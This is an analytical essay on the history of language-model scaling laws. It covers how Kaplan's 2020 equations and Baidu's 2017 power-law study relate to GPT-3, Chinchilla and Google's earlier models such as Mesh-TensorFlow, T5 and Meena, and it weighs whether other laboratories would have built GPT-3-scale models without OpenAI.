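"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data." A laboratory that followed this rule and received a large new computer would use most of the added compute to make its model larger.

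Brown and colleagues cite this analysis as the reason they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T5 but was trained on less than a third as many tokens. OpenAI could have used more text, because it had collected about 500 billion tokens and training used less than half of the largest part, the filtered web pages from Common Crawl.

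However, OpenAI did not follow the rule all the way. Kaplan and colleagues give a starting point of 1.3 billion parameters for one petaflop/s-day, so for GPT-3's budget the advised size is

1.3 billion × 3,640^0.73 ≈ 520 billion parameters.

The formula uses the minimum compute that could reach a given loss, which may be as little as half of what a real training run takes. With half the budget, it gives about 310 billion parameters. With either budget, GPT-3 was smaller than the formula's optimum and trained on more text. Brown and colleagues do not explain why they stopped at 175 billion. Perhaps a larger model was too hard to fit on the machines, or they did not fully trust a formula extrapolated so far beyond its data.

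### Which came first?

OpenAI had the equations before it published them in January 2020, so they could have influenced GPT-3 for longer than the short gap between that date and GPT-3's publication in May. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote a similar study that appeared after they had completed their work, and that study came out in September 2019. Kaplan also says that his group was looking at the trends in 2019.

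Brown says a group was putting the equations together just as he and others were starting on GPT-3. He was already working on GPT-3 when Google released T5 in October 2019. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, many of whom came from OpenAI, one founder gives the order as GPT-2, then the scaling laws, then GPT-3. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so the results would have reached the GPT-3 project long before OpenAI published them.

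So OpenAI used the equations to plan GPT-3, not just to justify it afterwards. Brown says that many of the plots informed how the team made the model. He describes the project as a test of three predictions: that the loss would keep falling with size, that learning from the prompt would improve, and that a lower loss would bring better results on most tasks. The first two came from the scaling-law study and the third from GPT-2, though he admits that there was not much evidence for the third. He says that the three together were "enough for OpenAI to be willing to invest" in a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

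The wish to scale up predated the 2020 scaling laws. Sutskever had asked for exponentially growing spending in 2017, and Microsoft agreed to invest in July 2019, when the equations may not have been finished. The study came partly out of this belief in scaling. According to the conversation among Anthropic's founders, it began in the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team wanted to forecast where AI was going and thought forecasts would help people take safety seriously.

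No dated record of the decision to train GPT-3 has come out, so we can't be sure what OpenAI would have done without the scaling laws. It would probably still have built a model much larger than GPT-2, since it had the money and encouraging results. A hundredfold jump in one step seems less likely. OpenAI would have had only four sizes of GPT-2 to go on, and a more cautious plan would have been to train a model ten times larger first and check the results.

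The scaling laws made conviction less necessary, because OpenAI was now extending a trend it had measured, although Kaplan says the trends gave his group "a lot of conviction". OpenAI still needed some conviction, because a 60% chance of staying on the predicted curve, with no guarantee that a lower loss would lead to useful abilities, was a risky basis for using so much of its compute. From January 2020, anyone who read the paper, including other laboratories, could also estimate how much a model of GPT-3's size should improve, months before GPT-3 existed.

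### The mistaken exponent

In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which reached a different result from the 2020 scaling laws. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) summarises that result as the best model size and the best amount of data both growing as C^0.50, where C is compute. With ten times as much compute, a laboratory should therefore make both about 3.2 times as large. By this rule, many large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had trained on. By 2023 Amodei was describing the same square-root rule as the basic logic of scaling in the Amodei and Midha interview.

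A few months earlier, DeepMind had described its model Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). DeepMind fitted a line to the losses of smaller models, with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and found that Gopher did worse than the line predicted on many kinds of text. Either the trend was bending or Gopher had trained for too short a time, and DeepMind could not yet tell which. Chinchilla's results later supported the second explanation.

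*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary, because the curves looked cleaner without it. Leaving it out makes almost no difference for a large model, but in a tiny one the table can contain most of the parameters.

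*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) gives both counts for a series of models. The smallest has 5.2 million parameters by the full count and 0.33 million by Kaplan's, and the largest has 902 million and 826 million. The full count therefore grows 174-fold across the series, while Kaplan's grows nearly 2,500-fold. Anyone using Kaplan's count on small models will find that the best size rises very steeply with compute. The slope flattens as the table becomes a smaller part of the model, and the table makes up less than 1% of GPT-3. The mistake was to extend the steep slope to models as large as GPT-3.

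Kaplan and colleagues also fitted curves that fall towards zero, although they knew that no model can predict text perfectly. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* recommends including a minimum loss in the equation. In Chinchilla's version, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above this minimum (an exponent of 0.178). The parameter count may not explain everything, either. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that short training runs might need different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and that they had not tested this.

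### What follows for the counterfactual

Both rules predict that more compute lowers the loss, so the case for spending more on language models still held after the correction. The mistake affected how OpenAI split the compute between model size and training data. The table shows how each rule would divide GPT-3's budget. The last row is only a rough guide because it is calculated from the same starting point, 1.3 billion parameters at one petaflop/s-day, with size growing as the square root of compute.

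| Way of dividing GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Advice of Kaplan and colleagues | 310–520 billion | 100–170 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Size growing as the square root of compute | about 80 billion | about 670 billion |

Without OpenAI, another laboratory could have matched GPT-3's loss with a smaller model and less compute. The date when a rival would have trained a model with 175 billion parameters is therefore a poor basis for estimating how long that result would have been delayed, and may overstate the delay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a way to calculate this kind of saving in compute. It assumes Chinchilla's formula is correct, calculates the loss of a model with Kaplan's proportions, and then finds how much compute a well-proportioned model would need to reach the same loss.

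But the rival would have had to find the right balance between model size and training data, and DeepMind published the better rule only after training Gopher. Without Kaplan's paper, researchers might have had less reason to study the question. Still, the older habit of training smaller models for longer was less wasteful than it looked in 2020. For T5's compute budget, Kaplan's formula gives up to 100 billion parameters and the square-root version gives about 25 billion. T5 had 11 billion, which was too small by either formula but much closer to the second figure.

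It is harder to say whether a model with 80 billion parameters and more training would have learned from examples as well as GPT-3 did. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the larger models also got more compute and reached a lower loss. Comparing them therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of lower loss. Since lower loss went with better results on most tasks, I expect a smaller model with more training would have had much the same abilities.

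The mistake is also evidence of who influenced whom. Two laboratories working independently could both discover that larger models work better, because it is true, but they are less likely to settle on the same wrong ratio of model size to training text. OpenAI's equations or GPT-3 itself therefore probably influenced any later model that was also too large for its training text.

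## Had Baidu already found the same regularity in 2017?

Baidu had found most of the same regularity by December 2017, two years before OpenAI published its equations. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017), by nine researchers at the Chinese search company, showed that in language modelling and three other fields, a network's error falls along a power law as its training data grows. The researchers suggested using these curves to plan spending on data and computers, but no one at Baidu trained a giant language model.

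### How Baidu measured the curve

Hestness and colleagues wanted to know how much a network improves with more data when the network is the right size for the data. They shuffled a large dataset and took samples from it, each about twice as large as the last: 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4% and so on. They tested every model on examples they had set aside.

Baidu's researchers looked for the best network size for each sample. They began with a leading design and removed features that stop a network from memorising its training data, because these can make a large network behave like a smaller one. On the smallest sample, they tried networks with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest error. They used its size to estimate which sizes to try on the next sample. They then plotted the lowest error for each sample against the amount of data.

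With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the equation

error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how steep the line is. Most earlier theory predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times as much data would halve the error. Baidu's values mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell more slowly with added data than theory predicted, and nobody could explain these values.

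The network has to grow with the data because a small network soon stops improving. In Baidu's speech-recognition tests, a model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million levelled off at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend line for longer. A researcher who added data without enlarging the model could easily have concluded that more data had stopped helping.

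The straight line also has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, Baidu's image classifiers did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected the error to stop falling once there was enough data, because some examples have wrong labels and some things are impossible to predict. None of their real tasks had reached that point.

The study used roughly 50 years of GPU time, about 75 times as much as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-1 half a year later. Baidu's laboratory was therefore willing to use a lot of computing to study scale, though it divided it among a great many models.

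### Language improved most slowly

The table shows the main results. The last column follows from the exponent: doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β.

| Field | Networks | Exponent β | Error removed by doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Two recurrent designs | about −0.066 | 4.5% |
| Language modelling, characters | Recurrent | −0.094 | 6.3% |
| Translation, German to English | Recurrent with attention | −0.128 | 8.5% |
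| Speech recognition | Two recurrent designs | about −0.299 | 19% |
| Image classification | Convolutional | −0.309 | 19% |

These exponents are only roughly comparable because each field measures error differently. The translation exponent, for example, is based on counts of wrong tokens, while the language-modelling exponents are based on the loss.

Hestness and colleagues considered the language-modelling trends the most robust, but these trends were also the flattest. At an exponent of −0.066, halving the loss of a word-level model would take more than 30,000 times as much text. They concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly, and that the potential gains were "immense" if someone could find a way to steepen the curve. A manager using these results to choose what to scale up would have had good reason to pick speech or images over language.

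The researchers found nothing that made the curves steeper. They compared two quite different recurrent designs for word-level modelling, and the loss fell at almost exactly the same rate in both. Increasing the number of layers from two to four made one design about 1.5% worse but did not change its slope. For character-level models, a different training algorithm lowered the whole curve by about 5% but barely changed the exponent. In speech recognition, two designs that produce text in different ways had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

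This was an argument for scaling, because if a better design only shifts the curve, its percentage advantage stays about the same as the data grows, while adding data and computing keeps bringing gains. Hestness and colleagues wrote that new designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and they described larger datasets and more computing as a "lower-risk complement" to looking for them. They argued for scale as the more predictable investment, which is not how people usually describe the decision to train GPT-3.

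Baidu's researchers had not tested a transformer, however. Google had published the design only six months earlier, and all of Baidu's language models were recurrent. Kaplan and colleagues later compared transformers with LSTMs, the most common recurrent design of the time. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they stopped benefiting from more context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving throughout the passage. A laboratory that had scaled up Baidu's models would probably have lowered their loss as predicted, but it might still have missed few-shot learning, which requires a model to use examples from much earlier in a long prompt.

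### What did OpenAI add?

The two studies covered similar ranges of data in relative terms. Baidu's largest sample for word-level models was 400 times its smallest, and OpenAI's was about 1,000 times its smallest. But Baidu used at most 40% of a billion-word collection, and OpenAI had about 40 times as much text as Baidu used. OpenAI's models also reached 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest speech and image models that Baidu lists have 193 million and 121 million.

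OpenAI's more important addition was an equation for compute. Hestness and colleagues had written in 2017 that their curves could help project how much computing a given accuracy would require, and that faster chips should bring predictable improvements. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos returned to the subject in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019). But the 2017 study related error and model size to data. It had no curve showing the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and no rule for dividing that compute between a larger model and more text, both of which OpenAI needed to plan GPT-3.

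### Should the model or the data grow faster?

The studies seem to disagree about how model size and data should grow together. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the best size for a word-level language model grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so the best model for ten times as much text was only 4.9 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In their related work section, they call Baidu's research "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but point out that Baidu found data growing faster than model size, while OpenAI found it growing more slowly.

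Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups asked different questions. Baidu fixed the amount of text and looked for the model that did best on it, however long the training took. Because the researchers had removed the protections against memorising, a model could be too large for its data, so each amount of text had a best model size.

OpenAI kept such protections and stopped training when the test loss stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues expected a larger model always to do better under these conditions, so no single size would be best for a given dataset. They asked instead how much text a model needs to keep a shortage from noticeably hurting its performance, and found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. Inverting Baidu's fit gives about 20 times as much text for a model eight times as large. Different networks and training methods may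 explain part of this gap, but neither study tested how much.

The advice OpenAI used for GPT-3 answered yet another question, how to divide a fixed amount of compute when there is plenty of text. Baidu's researchers had not set a compute budget, so their result neither supports nor contradicts this advice.

It is still possible to work out what would have happened if a laboratory had used Baidu's fit as a rule for compute. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, compute grows as model size × data, or as data^1.69. This gives

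data ∝ C^0.59, model size ∝ C^0.41.

The Chinchilla study of 2022 put the exponents for data and model size at about 0.50 each, whereas OpenAI had put them at 0.27 and 0.73. Baidu's older result would therefore have been closer to this correction than OpenAI's was. This was partly luck, since Hestness and colleagues were measuring something else on small recurrent networks. But a laboratory that knew only their study would have had no reason to train such a large model on so little text.

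### Did OpenAI find the curve independently?

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3, had seen similar curves at Baidu before OpenAI existed. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that he joined Baidu in November 2014, when the Stanford professor Andrew Ng was assembling a team in Silicon Valley with a budget of $100 million. Amodei worked on Deep Speech 2, a network that turned recordings directly into text. According to 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), a Chinese profile of Amodei, the system learned Mandarin from 9,400 hours of speech. Amodei is listed first among the paper's 34 authors only because the list is alphabetical.

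Deep Speech 2 reported that the share of words its system got wrong fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in training data. Hestness and colleagues later cited this as an example of a power law. Amodei told Big Technology that the speech research "had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends."

In Nutanix's podcast interview *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), Greg Diamos, who worked with Amodei at Baidu and is an author of the 2017 study, describes how the study began. In the transcript from Connected Social Media, he says the first plot came from Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the speech team who had been systematically varying the system's settings. Accuracy seemed to follow a simple equation in the amount of data and the size of the model. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and decided to find out whether the effect was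 real. They spent about a year trying to reproduce it in other fields and "absolutely could not break it".

Diamos also says that Amodei understood the implications and took the idea into GPT-2. That is plausible, but Amodei left Baidu at the end of 2015, so he could have taken only part of it directly from the laboratory, mainly the speech results. The study of four fields came out two years later, when he was already at OpenAI. Diamos was speaking after ChatGPT had made the importance of scaling obvious, and he misdates the study to 2016.

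Documents from the time give firmer evidence of a connection. When OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019, it cited Baidu's study and said that similar trends seemed to continue beyond a billion parameters, though with much more noise. Kaplan and colleagues cited both the 2017 study and its 2019 follow-up. Rewon Child, one of Kaplan's coauthors, had written a speech-recognition paper in 2017 with Adam Coates, who directed Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory.

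OpenAI's scaling laws therefore don't count as an independent discovery of the basic curve. Some of the researchers behind them knew Baidu's result, and at least one had formed his expectations partly at Baidu. OpenAI didn't necessarily need Baidu's help, since any group that trained enough models of different sizes would have seen the curve, and Kaplan came to the question from physics. But the influence the documents show is Baidu's on OpenAI, so Baidu's finding would still exist without OpenAI.

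### Where Baidu's researchers went

The people who had measured the curve soon joined several of the organisations building large language models. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou moved to Google, where both helped write the T5 paper. Mostofa Patwary went to NVIDIA and was second author of the Megatron-LM paper. Two of his co-authors there, Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, had worked on Deep Speech 2. Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI and helped build Jukebox, a music-generating model that came out a month before GPT-3. He also co-wrote OpenAI's second study of scaling laws, in October 2020, which extended the equations to images and video.

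So Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI all employed people who had spent a year establishing that error falls predictably with scale. Of the four organisations that built the best-known large models of the period, only Microsoft has no obvious connection of this kind. Ignorance of this relationship therefore cannot explain why Google and NVIDIA did not build a model of GPT-3's size.

These moves also make the other large models weaker evidence that many groups came to believe in scale separately. If Narang and Zhou argued for a larger T5, or Patwary for a larger Megatron-LM, they may have been drawing on the same Baidu experiments that had impressed Amodei. There is no record of what they argued, and their teams may have wanted engineers who could train large networks for other reasons. But unlike the influence of GPT-2, this shared background would have existed without OpenAI.

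### Finding the curve and acting on it

Other researchers had found much the same pattern before Baidu. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs trained classifiers on small samples and fitted power laws to predict how they would do on the full dataset, so as to avoid wasting computer time on poor designs. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs on up to a billion words to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and they suggested that researchers might do better to spend money on collecting text than on inventing algorithms. Hestness and colleagues judged that Banko and Brill's results, too, appeared to follow a power law.

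Google also had evidence from July 2017, when Chen Sun and colleagues reported tests with 300 million images and concluded that performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues found this conclusion curious because they saw power laws throughout their own results. But the two kinds of curve can look alike over a limited range, and both mean that much more data continues to help.

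The similar study from September 2019 in Kaplan and colleagues' footnote was by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its equation predicted error from model size and the amount of data together, for both images and text. Rosenfeld's group had also read Baidu's study, so its equation and OpenAI's share a source, but neither group seems to have taken its equation from the other.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most scientific discoveries are "multiples", meaning that two or more people make them independently. He thought many discoveries with only one discoverer would have been multiples too, but other people working towards the same result stopped when they read that someone had found it. If he was right, removing one discoverer seldom delays a finding by much, because the knowledge and tools that made it possible are usually available to others.

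The scaling curve fits this description well. Researchers at Bell Labs, Microsoft, Baidu and Google found versions of it in different kinds of data, and Rosenfeld's group had an equation for model size and data four months before OpenAI published its own. Without OpenAI, a laboratory that wanted to forecast a large language model's performance could probably have measured the curves it needed within about a year, the time Diamos's group took to cover four fields.

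But Merton was writing about how people discover things, and training GPT-3 was a decision about how to spend money. Even after a finding is published, each organisation still has to decide whether to spend millions of dollars on it rather than on other projects. Banko and Brill recommended spending on data in 2001, and Baidu called scale the lower-risk option in 2017, but neither result led anyone to train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Several groups found the curve, which is strong evidence that the knowledge did not depend on OpenAI but much weaker evidence that someone else would have made the investment.

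### Why Baidu did not act on it

Baidu wanted better products, and a language model was only one component of them. Diamos recalls that the company used language models in speech recognition "basically as a spell check", to choose the most likely words when the sound was unclear. A much better language model would have made the transcripts only somewhat more accurate, which could hardly justify an enormous training run. Coates told Y Combinator (2017) that his laboratory also wanted to "solve the last mile", meaning to get research to work reliably enough for a finished product.

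Diamos now says that Baidu's researchers had found a "repeatable recipe for intelligence" and understood what that implied. Their 2017 study gives little sign that they saw it that way. Hestness and colleagues discussed debugging, setting accuracy targets, deciding when to collect more data and designing chips. They wrote about improving several known applications, and did not suggest that a single model might learn to do many different tasks. Some of them may have privately hoped for more, but they did not argue for a larger language model on that basis.

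Baidu also faced technical obstacles. On the largest datasets, its researchers most often ran out of GPU memory, and their longest training runs took six weeks. They knew they could split a model across several GPUs, but this would have required major changes to their software. Patwary later worked on this problem at NVIDIA, where Megatron-LM split a transformer across GPUs. Baidu was also using recurrent networks, which make poor use of GPUs. It could have switched to transformers in 2018, as OpenAI did with GPT-1, so these obstacles better explain why it did not build a giant model in 2017 than why it did not start on one afterwards.

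By then the laboratory had lost its leader and much of its independence. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026) describes a contest between Ng's researchers and the engineers who ran speech recognition for Baidu's search business. Ng's laboratory had advanced methods but little access to real users' recordings, which the search division controlled. The engineers narrowly won an internal test, yet Baidu put their team under Ng, and the engineers' leader left. Even then, Deep Speech did not widely replace the existing system. This account relies partly on unnamed insiders and company rumour, but Big Technology also reports internal disputes over control of the laboratory's technology and resources.

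Ng left in March 2017, and 成 writes that a few months later Baidu merged the laboratory into its self-driving unit and other departments. Big Technology seems to place the laboratory's collapse earlier, around the time Musk was recruiting for OpenAI in 2015. The later date fits the other evidence better, since Coates was still speaking for the laboratory in August 2017. Some of the work continued after the merger. In September 2018 Hestness, still at Baidu, gave a talk in San Francisco called *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. Even so, the study came out nine months after Ng left, and he had been the person best placed to ask Baidu's leaders for a much larger budget.

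Baidu's internal troubles cannot explain why nobody else acted, because the study was public and people noticed it. A blog review from March 2018, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, called it a wonderful study that "could even impact company strategies in some cases". The study showed that loss in language modelling would fall slowly and reliably as data and models grew, but laboratories lacked a reason to want a very low loss, because in 2017 a better language model was mostly useful for things like correcting transcripts. GPT-1's results on other tasks gave them a reason in June 2018, and from then on any laboratory could have put the two findings together.

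## How far had Google scaled language models by mid-2020?

Google was in a better position than any other company to put those two findings together. It had invented the transformer, it designed its own chips for training neural networks, and it had been indexing the web since 1998. By January 2020 it had trained a language model, the chatbot Meena, using more than a third as much compute as GPT-3 took. But Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters.

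Compute gives a clearer measure than parameter count of how far Google had scaled language models by mid-2020, because the comparison with OpenAI by parameters depends on the type of model. Google's largest dense language model had a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3, and its largest mixture of experts had more than three times as many.

### Large models before the transformer

Google built a very large language model long before it used neural networks to build them. Jeff Dean, now its chief scientist, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* about a 2007 translation system that counted how often every five-word sequence appeared in two trillion words of web text. Dean compressed the counts to fit in the memory of 200 machines. Noam Shazeer, another longtime Google researcher, told Patel that he never expected such counts to become artificial intelligence, but that neural language models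 impressed him much more. He thought predicting the next word was "the best problem in the world" because it is simple to state, there is almost unlimited text to learn from, and a program that did it very well could do nearly anything.

Shazeer said this long after language models had succeeded, but his publications support him. He co-wrote *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), which describes recurrent networks trained on about 800 million words of news. The researchers measured perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Their best single model lowered the record from 51.3 to 30.0.

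That model had 1.04 billion parameters, three years before GPT-2. However, 820 million of them were in the final layer, which needs its own set of numbers for each of almost 800,000 words. Under the heading "Size Matters", Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that their best models were the largest they could fit in a GPU's memory. Their best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs. Google later put the speed of this kind of model at 1.09 trillion operations a second per GPU, which gives

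32 × 1.09 × 10^12 × 1.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^19 operations.

This is about three times what the large transformer of 2017 took. Rafal Jozefowicz then moved to OpenAI, where he worked with Radford and Sutskever on the sentiment neuron.

A year later, Google found a way to add parameters without adding much computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put up to 131,072 small networks, called experts, between two recurrent layers. A gating network chose a few of them for each word. The largest model had 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3, but it needed only about 8 million multiplications and as many additions per word. Training on 100 billion words of Google News therefore took roughly

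6 × (8 × 10^6) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations,

leaving out the final layer. GPT-3 took about 65,000 times as much.

Adding experts lowered perplexity up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39% lower than for an ordinary network that did the same amount of computation. At 137 billion parameters, perplexity rose, possibly because each expert saw too little of the text. The Google researchers wrote that they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and that more hardware should make it possible. They wrote this 17 months before GPT-1, so their wish to build an enormous language model did not come from OpenAI. But they wanted lower perplexity and better translation, and did not suggest that one model might learn many tasks from text alone.

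### Google had a larger model than GPT-2 first

*Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh et al., January 2018) introduced a decoder-only transformer, which only predicts the next token. The Google researchers used it to write Wikipedia articles from source documents because it could handle much longer inputs than the original transformer. OpenAI adopted this type of model for GPT-1 and cited their paper.

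Google's best-known language model of that year, *BERT*, was of a different kind. It uses the text on both sides of a position, which helps it classify a passage or answer questions about it but makes it bad at continuing a text. Google designed it for fine-tuning, and it set records on eleven tasks with only one layer added for each. Brown and colleagues estimate that its larger version took 5.3 × 10^20 operations to train.

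A month after BERT, and before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Google also had a decoder-only model more than three times the size of GPT-2. It came from a project to remove the memory limit that Jozefowicz and colleagues had run into. The usual way to train on many processors is to put a complete copy of the model on each one and give each copy different examples, so the model has to fit in one processor's memory. In *Mesh-TensorFlow*, Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) presented a programming language that makes it easier to split the model across processors as well. They used it to train seven language models with 140 million to 4.9 billion parameters.

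The models kept improving with size. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 8.74 for the smallest model to 6.01 for the largest, equivalent to a drop in loss from 2.17 to 1.79 nats. Google therefore had its own curve of loss against model size, with more sizes than OpenAI published for GPT-2 three months later.

But Google trained the 4.9-billion-parameter model on news for only 13 hours. At the speed of 6 × 10^15 operations a second that Shazeer and colleagues report for their largest models, this comes to

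13 × 3,600 × (6 × 10^15) ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 operations,

about half of BERT's total. The news collection was also the same small one as in 2016, and its sentences were in random order, so a model could learn almost nothing from it about how one sentence bears on the next. The model passed over this text ten times. The last doubling in size lowered perplexity on news only from 24.1 to 24.0, and the researchers suspected that the largest model had begun to memorise its training data.

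Google's researchers also asked different questions from OpenAI's. They measured perplexity, trained separate models for translation, and printed sentences that the language models wrote after the words "According to Ray Kurzweil". They noticed that larger models showed more knowledge of the world. Radford and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-2, on more varied text and tested whether it could answer questions, summarise and translate without further training. Google could have run these tests, but it would have needed better training text to get interesting results.

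Google had the compute for a longer run. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that in December 2018 Google used 2.9 × 10^21 operations on an automated search for a better version of the transformer. That was ten times the compute of the 4.9-billion-parameter run, and enough to train the same model on about 100 billion tokens instead of 8 billion. The search was meant to improve the transformer's design rather than increase its size, and it produced a version that translated as well with 37% fewer parameters.

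### Shazeer's proposal for a supercomputer

Someone at Google did propose spending far more. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, given at a conference on computer chips, Shazeer (2025) again showed slides from 2018, followed by one that read "I Told You So". In the old slides he argued against small language models, saying that people who kept their models small had too little training data, had computers that were too slow, or lacked Mesh-TensorFlow.

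He illustrated the effect of size with two invented Wikipedia articles about Abraham Lincoln. A model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". A model with 5 billion parameters wrote a plausible biography of a lawyer who became president, though it got many of the facts wrong, including which president he was.

Then he worked out what a much larger model would need:

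10^11 parameters × 10^11 tokens × 6 = 6 × 10^22 operations.

A week has about 600,000 seconds, so finishing in a week would take a machine that performs 10^17 operations a second, about 17 times as fast as the cluster that trained the 4.9-billion-parameter model. The next slide reads "So build a supercomputer".

The planned run would have trained a model with a little over half of GPT-3's parameters on a third as many tokens, using about a fifth of the compute. By OpenAI's 2020 compute equation, the model's loss would have been only about 9% higher than GPT-3's. Shazeer's slides list a price of $1.35 an hour for a device that does 10^14 operations a second. At that price, running a thousand of them for a week would cost about $225,000. Failed runs, staff and the work of connecting so many chips would have added to this, but Google could clearly have afforded the total.

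Shazeer also assumed that a model with 100 times as many parameters needs 100 times as many tokens, so the compute needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. DeepMind found the same relationship in its 2022 Chinchilla study. Shazeer allowed only one token per parameter, even fewer than GPT-3's 1.7, so his first model would have been trained on too little text. But under his rule the shortage would not have worsened with each larger model, as it would have under OpenAI's 2020 equations.

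The slides are good evidence that someone outside OpenAI wanted a model of roughly GPT-3's size, but they are not wholly independent of OpenAI's work. To justify training on trillions of words, Shazeer pointed to generative pre-training followed by fine-tuning on many tasks, which he credited to Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, so he had seen GPT-1's results. He could have made the same proposal if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-1. If OpenAI had never existed, he would still have had the 2017 goal of a trillion parameters and the software to pursue it, but not his best argument for why a company should pay for it.

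Shazeer chose to show these slides again because he had turned out to be right, and Google may have had many equally confident proposals that nobody remembers. Google's push for larger language models also depended heavily on him. He co-wrote seven of the nine papers that mark its progress from the 2016 recurrent network to mid-2020, all except the BERT and Meena papers. His belief in scale seems to have been as strong as anyone's at OpenAI, but he could not by himself commit a large share of Google's resources to it.

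### What T5 showed Google about scale

In September 2019 Google trained T5, its largest dense language model of the period, with 11 billion parameters. Training took 20 days on 512 third-generation TPUs, Google's own training chips. Brown and colleagues estimate the compute at 3.3 × 10^22 operations, about a tenth of GPT-3's. Patterson and colleagues used the chips' measured speed to estimate it at 4.05 × 10^22, about an eighth of GPT-3's. Both estimates are below the 6 × 10^22 that Shazeer, who also worked on T5, had proposed the year before.

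T5's researchers wanted to find out which methods of pre-training and fine-tuning worked best. They trained their models to restore missing pieces of text, then fine-tuned them. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports the best results up to then on 18 of 24 tasks and describes the increase to 11 billion parameters as "the most important ingredient" in T5's best performance. The researchers also found that a larger model trained for fewer steps often did better than a smaller one trained on more data. OpenAI published similar advice three months later.

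They thought scale explained only part of the improvement. In one experiment, they trained their original 220-million-parameter model on about 30 times as much text. Its score on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, rose from 71.4 to 73.9. A model of the same size that also used their improved methods scored 75.6, so those methods added 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 from the additional text. For translation from English to German, going from 770 million parameters to 11 billion raised the BLEU score only from 32.0 to 32.1. They thought training only on English text might be part of the reason.

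They thought scaling up might continue to help as hardware got cheaper, and cited Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". But they discussed this under the heading "The inconvenience of large models", called for research on cheaper models, and doubted that pre-training on a trillion tokens was an efficient way to give a model general knowledge. They had run into this inconvenience themselves, because the server that ran the official test for one question-answering benchmark was not powerful enough for their largest models.

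This caution was reasonable given what T5's researchers were measuring. On SuperGLUE, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 86.4, the 11-billion-parameter version 88.9, and people 89.8, so a model ten times larger could hardly have improved much. GPT-3, given examples in the prompt, later scored 71.8, far below T5. By that measure, OpenAI used eight to ten times as much compute to train a worse model. The case for GPT-3 was few-shot learning, which a lab that fine-tuned all its models had no reason to measure.

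### A third of GPT-3's compute went into a small chatbot

Training Meena took nearly three times as much compute as training T5, although Meena had less than a quarter of the parameters. Adiwardana and colleagues trained it on 40 billion words (61 billion tokens) of public social media conversations, using 1,024 TPUs for 30 days. Meena went through this data 164 times and so processed about 10 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as GPT-3.

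Patterson and colleagues measured the speed of the chips during this work at 42.3 × 10^12 operations a second. Multiplying it out gives

1,024 × (42.3 × 10^12) × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.12 × 10^23 operations,

or 36% of GPT-3's total. Meena ran in December 2019 and Google published it in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper.

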